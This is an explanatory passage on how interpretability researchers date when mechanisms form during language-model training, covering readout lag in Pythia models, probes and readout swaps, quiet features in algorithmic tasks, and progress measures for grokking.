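Measuring the loss after switching off a circuit can reveal the circuit only if the model's output already depends on it. Loss trajectories have the same limitation, so they can date a mechanism later than it formed. He and colleagues looked for such delays in language models and traced some of them to the readout. Researchers have found delays with other causes in small networks trained on arithmetic. (The hidden breakthroughs that Kangaslahti and colleagues describe are a separate matter, because averaging hides those, not a delay.)

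### Where a change in a score comes from

A token's score, or logit, is the dot product of its row in the readout, *w*, with the model's last hidden state, *h*. Between two checkpoints, training changes the hidden state by Δ*h* and the row by Δ*w*, so the new score is (*h* + Δ*h*) · (*w* + Δ*w*). Multiplying this out and subtracting the old score gives

change in score = Δ*h* · *w* + *h* · Δ*w* + Δ*h* · Δ*w*

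The three terms are the effects of the new hidden state under the old readout, the new readout on the old hidden state, and the two changing together. The score alone doesn't show how large each term is.

The formula also works for the margin between two answers, if *w* is the row for "are" minus the row for "is". Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2) and *w* is (1, −1). The margin is −1, so the model gives "is" the higher score. Later the hidden state is (1, 3) and *w* is (1, 1), so the margin is 4. The change in the hidden state contributes −1 to this rise of 5, the change in the readout contributes 4, and their joint change contributes 2.

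A readout swap scores the old hidden state with the new readout. Here it gives a margin of 3, which favours "are" even though the hidden state is the same. He and colleagues found a real case in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. After "The keys to the cabinet", the hidden state at step 1,000 favours "is" under the readout from that step and "are" under the readout from the end of training.

The example is not typical. On 320 similar prompts, the step-1,000 readout already preferred the right verb 80% of the time, and the final readout raised this to 92.5%. When He and colleagues rotated the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%. A rotation preserves the distances and angles between rows, so the gain came from how the final rows were oriented relative to the hidden state. The axes a model uses can also drift during training, so a swap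 between distant checkpoints can reflect that drift as well as what the readout has learned.

### What a probe decodes and what the model expresses

A linear probe is a classifier that bypasses the model's readout and predicts a label from a weighted sum of the entries in a hidden state. He and colleagues trained probes to tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and tested them on nouns left out of the training. They call the probe's accuracy "availability" and use "expression" for how often the model's own readout scores the right answer above the wrong one. They also tried readouts from other checkpoints, excluding the final one, and recorded the best accuracy.

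| Model and test | Probe, untrained model | Probe, step 512 | Own readout, step 512 | Best other readout, step 512 | Own readout, step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9 billion, simple agreement | 60% | 93% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
| 6.9 billion, agreement across a phrase | 43% | 95% | 49% | 48% | 90% |
| 6.9 billion, "himself" or "herself" | 60% | 63% | 48% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 billion, simple agreement | 45% | 97% | 50% | 49% | 100% |
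| 1 billion, agreement across a phrase | 53% | 98% | 48% | 48% | 93% |

At step 512, the probes could identify the subject's number almost perfectly, while the models' own choices of verb were no better than chance. Those choices had already improved by step 1,000, so the lag appears at only one checkpoint. Nobody can measure it more precisely from the public Pythia checkpoints, because there are none between steps 512 and 1,000. The reflexive pronouns show no such lag.

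Agreement apparently lagged partly because the hidden states had to change before a readout could use the information about the subject's number. If a slow readout were the full explanation, a later readout should have been able to extract the number from the step-512 hidden states, but none of the intermediate readouts did better than chance.

The lag can also look longer in accuracy than in a loss trajectory. In the simple agreement test, half of the subjects are singular, so a model that always prefers "is" scores 50%. A model whose margin for "are" is −3 after singular subjects and −1 after plural ones still always prefers "is", but its odds of "are" relative to "is" are already about seven times as high after plural subjects as after singular ones. Its loss on "are" could therefore have started to fall while its accuracy was still at chance. Comparing the average margins for singular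 and plural subjects would reveal this partial expression.

Probes can also decode information that the model doesn't use. Before the 6.9-billion-parameter model was trained, a probe on its hidden states identified with 92% accuracy which of two people in a short story was to receive an object, and with 86% accuracy which of two numbers was larger. The model had learned nothing about either task, but its hidden states retained traces of the words and their order, from which the probe could compute the answer. For agreement, the probe's low starting accuracy rules out this explanation but doesn't show that the model uses what the probe finds.

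He and colleagues provide some causal evidence that it does. They identified eight directions in the final readout that favour the right verb and removed them from the 1-billion-parameter model's hidden states at step 1,000. This shortened the hidden states by at most 1% but lowered the accuracy of the model's own readout from 78% to 50%. The same test at step 512 would be uninformative, because accuracy was already at chance.

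The gap between a model's internals and its output sometimes remains at the end of training. On prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", the finished 6.9-billion-parameter model preferred the right verb only 75% of the time, although a probe of its internals was almost always right.

### When the readout reorganises

To date changes in the readout itself, He and colleagues fitted a crosscoder to its weights. The crosscoder approximates every token's row at every checkpoint as a sum of a few features:

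row of token *v* at checkpoint *t* ≈ Σ<sub>f</sub> *a*<sub>v,f</sub>(*t*) *D*<sub>f</sub>(*t*)

Here *D*<sub>f</sub>(*t*) is the vector for feature *f* at that checkpoint, and *a*<sub>v,f</sub>(*t*) is how strongly the token uses it. This strength is the same at every checkpoint where the feature is active for the token, and zero at the others. The length and direction of *D*<sub>f</sub> can change between checkpoints, so researchers can see a feature grow, shrink or rotate. The method uses the saved weights and needs no text.

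He and colleagues combined six measures of change, including how much the features grew or shrank and how far they rotated. In Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, the combined score stood out most between steps 512 and about 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. To test whether this was a coincidence, they shifted the six measures in time independently of one another, which gave a *p*-value of 0.005 for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest. Of 21 crosscoders fitted with different settings and seeds, 20 gave the same window.

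The boundaries are approximate, because He and colleagues fixed the width of the window in advance and had few checkpoints in this period. Simpler measures of movement in the readout peaked slightly earlier, by step 512. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked 1% to 3% of the way through the main training stage, but the peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance (*p* = 0.12).

The rows also became organised by meaning at about this time. He and colleagues trained probes on the rows to recognise 35 word categories, such as nouns for animals. In the 160-million-parameter model, median accuracy rose from 50% before training to 87% at the end, and all 35 categories were decodable by step 1,000.

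He and colleagues measured how much this affects token losses by swapping readouts between checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model and testing on Wikipedia articles in nine languages. Replacing the model's own readout with the one from step 1,000 lowered the mean loss by 1.50 nats for hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats for those from step 512. But English made up only 2.3% of the test tokens, while it makes up most of Pythia's training data. On the English text alone, the best swap lowered the loss by only 0.05 nats at step 256 and 0.06 at step 512. From step 1,000 onwards, the loss in every language was lowest with the model's own readout or the one from the next checkpoint tested. In English, then, a slow readout delays the fall in average loss only slightly, though it could matter more for particular tokens.

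### Changing only the readout's learning rate

To test whether the readout's speed of learning affects when information reaches the output, He and colleagues trained models with 31 million parameters on 10 billion tokens. Three runs had the same starting weights and data order, and differed only in the learning rate of the readout:

| Readout learning rate | Median step at which features peaked | Best gain from a swap at step 256 | Gap between probe and output closed by | Loss at step 128, relative to the ordinary run | Final loss |
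|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 times | 128 | 0.91 nats | Step 2,048 | +0.88 nats | 3.41 nats |
| Ordinary | 64 | At most 0.05 nats | Step 1,024 | – | 3.38 nats |
| 4 times | 32 | None | Step 1,024 | −1.20 nats | 3.37 nats |

The slow readout limited predictions. The model's hidden states at step 256 supported much better predictions than its readout could make from them, and rotating the later readout to match did not remove the gain. In a fourth run, halving the warm-up (the period in which the learning rate rises to its peak) did not change the timing of the features. This makes it less likely that the end of warm-up, at step 1,430, determines when Pythia's readout reorganises.

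These runs show that the readout can cause a delay, but they are weaker evidence of how much delay it normally causes. At the ordinary learning rate, a swap gained at most 0.05 nats, close to the figures for English in the larger model. Each setting also had only one run, so the small differences between final losses may be due to chance. The readout held about 42% of the weights in these runs but about 10% in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

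The probe in this experiment predicted which of four groups, sorted by word frequency, the next token belonged to, so the experiment doesn't show that a faster readout makes grammar or any other particular skill appear sooner. Changing the readout also changes the gradients that pass back through it, so the hidden states differed between runs too.

At step 128, the model with the fast readout had a loss more than 2 nats lower than the model with the slow readout, but their final losses differed by only 0.04 nats. This early gap matters in practice for studies of loss trajectories, since a learning time measured in this period could shift because of a setting that has little effect on the finished model.

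### Features that form during a plateau

Even a fully developed readout can't lower the loss if the model has only some of the parts it needs. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* looks for such parts in transformers trained on ten tasks:

- binary addition, binary multiplication and a majority vote among groups of bits;
- finding the stretch of a number sequence with the largest sum, and choosing activities that don't overlap;
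- breadth-first search, depth-first search, shortest paths, topological sorting and minimum spanning trees, all on small graphs.

The models had 4 or 16 layers and hidden states with 8 to 512 entries, which implies very roughly 3,000 to 50 million weights. Each model saw every training example at most once. In six of the tasks, the loss barely improved over a wide range of training compute and then fell quickly. Before the drop, it was nearly constant for addition and three other tasks, but was already falling slowly for multiplication and breadth-first search.

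The researchers trained probes to detect intermediate results that a standard algorithm would use, such as the carry in addition. Some of these results became easier to decode before the loss dropped sharply. The researchers call these quiet features, and found them both by comparing runs with different amounts of compute and by following a single run.

In binary addition, learning to compute the carry might not lower a model's loss at first. Each bit of the answer is 1 if an odd number of three bits are 1: the two input bits and the carry. As in the parity tasks of Michaud and colleagues, knowing two of the three gives no information about the answer, so a model could compute the carry correctly and still have to guess until it can combine the carry with both input bits. In ordinary text, partial information usually improves prediction, so such plateaus may be less common.

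However, decoding the carry doesn't prove that the model has computed it. If *x*<sub>1</sub> and *y*<sub>1</sub> are the lowest bits of the two numbers, the carry into the third column is 1 exactly when

*x*<sub>1</sub> + *y*<sub>1</sub> + 2(*x*<sub>2</sub> + *y*<sub>2</sub>) ≥ 4

A linear probe can calculate this sum itself if the hidden state contains separate copies of the four input bits. So part of what looks like an emerging carry could be attention heads learning to gather the inputs. The control, which runs the same probes on untrained models, can't rule this out because those models haven't learned which inputs to gather.

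Ablation is a stronger test. The researchers removed the part of the hidden state that the probe relied on, so that the probe could no longer tell the two labels apart, and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing a random direction:

| Task and feature removed | Ordinary loss | Random direction removed | Feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits: carry | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | 0.031 |
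| Addition, 64 bits: carry | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | 0.046 |
| Addition, 16 bits: next input bit | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |
| Addition, 32 bits: next input bit | Below 0.000001 | 0.00004 | 0.79 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits: carry | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| Largest sum, 64 numbers: whether the previous number is negative | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points: queue of points to visit | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.128 |

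Most of the features evidently contribute to the result, but some are not strictly needed. A loss of 0.031 nats means an average probability of about 97% for the right token, whereas guessing a bit at random gives 0.69 nats. The 16-bit model must therefore have kept most of its information about carries elsewhere, perhaps in other directions or layers. Removing the next input bit had no effect on that model, although it ruined addition in the 32-bit model.

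The near-zero losses before ablation also show that these addition models had already learned the task. The ablations therefore test what a trained model uses, not whether the features present during the plateau became part of the solution. They may not have, since many quiet features again became harder to decode after the loss fell, and the paper suggests that the models may have switched to other representations. Tracking one feature's direction through a single training run would help show whether the early version developed into the later one.

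A plateau can also have more than one cause. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) studied mainly shallow transformers on algorithmic tasks. It found that during the plateau, the models often develop a partial solution, but they also tend to repeat themselves, and their hidden states for different tokens become nearly parallel. Such states produce similar rankings of the possible answers, which would make it hard for any readout to express a partial solution.

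### Grokking and the competition with memorised answers

Before either of these studies, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) tracked a mechanism that did not yet affect the loss. It did this to explain grokking in addition modulo 113, the task for which Hu and colleagues later mapped training states. The network soon memorised its training pairs but took around 10,000 passes through the data to solve nearly all the others.

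By examining the finished network, they found that it treats the numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b*, it computes sines and cosines of both, combines them using trigonometric identities, and gives each possible answer *c* a score roughly proportional to

Σ<sub>k</sub> cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

with some frequencies weighted more than others. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. With a single frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, but the network uses five, and their near misses fall on different answers. Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's logits.

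Nanda and colleagues then defined two progress measures. Restricted loss is the loss after removing every frequency except the five, which measures how well the trigonometric mechanism works alone. Excluded loss is the loss after removing only those five, which measures how well the network performs without the mechanism. As the network comes to depend on the mechanism, restricted loss falls and excluded loss rises. Both changed steadily before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs.

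"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" divides training into memorisation, circuit formation and cleanup. During cleanup, weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) removes the weights that store memorised answers. The test loss drops suddenly in this phase, after the network has already learned the general mechanism.

Memorisation can keep the loss high on unseen examples even when the network already has a working circuit. Suppose that for an unseen pair, the trigonometric circuit adds 5 to the score of the right answer, while the memorising weights add 8 to the score of a wrong one. Counting only these two answers, the loss is 3.05 nats. If weight decay reduces the memorising contribution to 2, the loss falls to 0.05 nats, although the circuit hasn't changed.

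This cause of delay may matter less in language-model pretraining, where most text appears only once or a few times. The quiet-features experiments never repeated a training example, so their plateaus need a different explanation. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking even in an algorithm that learns modular arithmetic without a neural network or gradient descent.

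Progress measures also have a practical drawback. Researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, as Barez and colleagues note. Nanda and colleagues needed a trained network to find out which five frequencies to track. Their measures can therefore show in retrospect when the circuit formed, but nobody could have used them during that first run to predict that the network was about to generalise.

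### How far back to search

A learning time taken from a loss curve marks when a mechanism begins to affect the output, which may be well after it formed. Researchers looking for the mechanism should therefore start their search before the drop. How far before depends on the likely cause of the delay. In Pythia, a slow readout is a plausible cause only in roughly the first 1,000 steps, so it is unlikely to have distorted a learning time of 50,000 steps. A missing component or competition from another mechanism could delay the drop at any stage.

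The search should extend back through training until the proposed mechanism scores no higher than it does in an untrained model, since no fixed number of steps will suit every case. The score should not depend on the model's output. The prefix-matching score for an induction head is one example. The rise in loss after an ablation does depend on the output, so dating a circuit by that rise alone could reproduce the delay between the internal change and the change in loss.

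Suppose the loss on closing brackets falls between steps 3,000 and 3,200. A researcher finds a head that, from step 1,800, attends from the end of a bracketed phrase back to its opening bracket. Removing the head raises the loss only from step 3,000 onwards. The researcher can then score the hidden states from step 2,000 with the readout from step 3,200. If this lowers the loss on closing brackets much more than the loss on equally common tokens, the readout probably contributed to the delay. If it doesn't, the researcher can next look for a component that uses the head's output and forms between steps 1,800 and 3,000.
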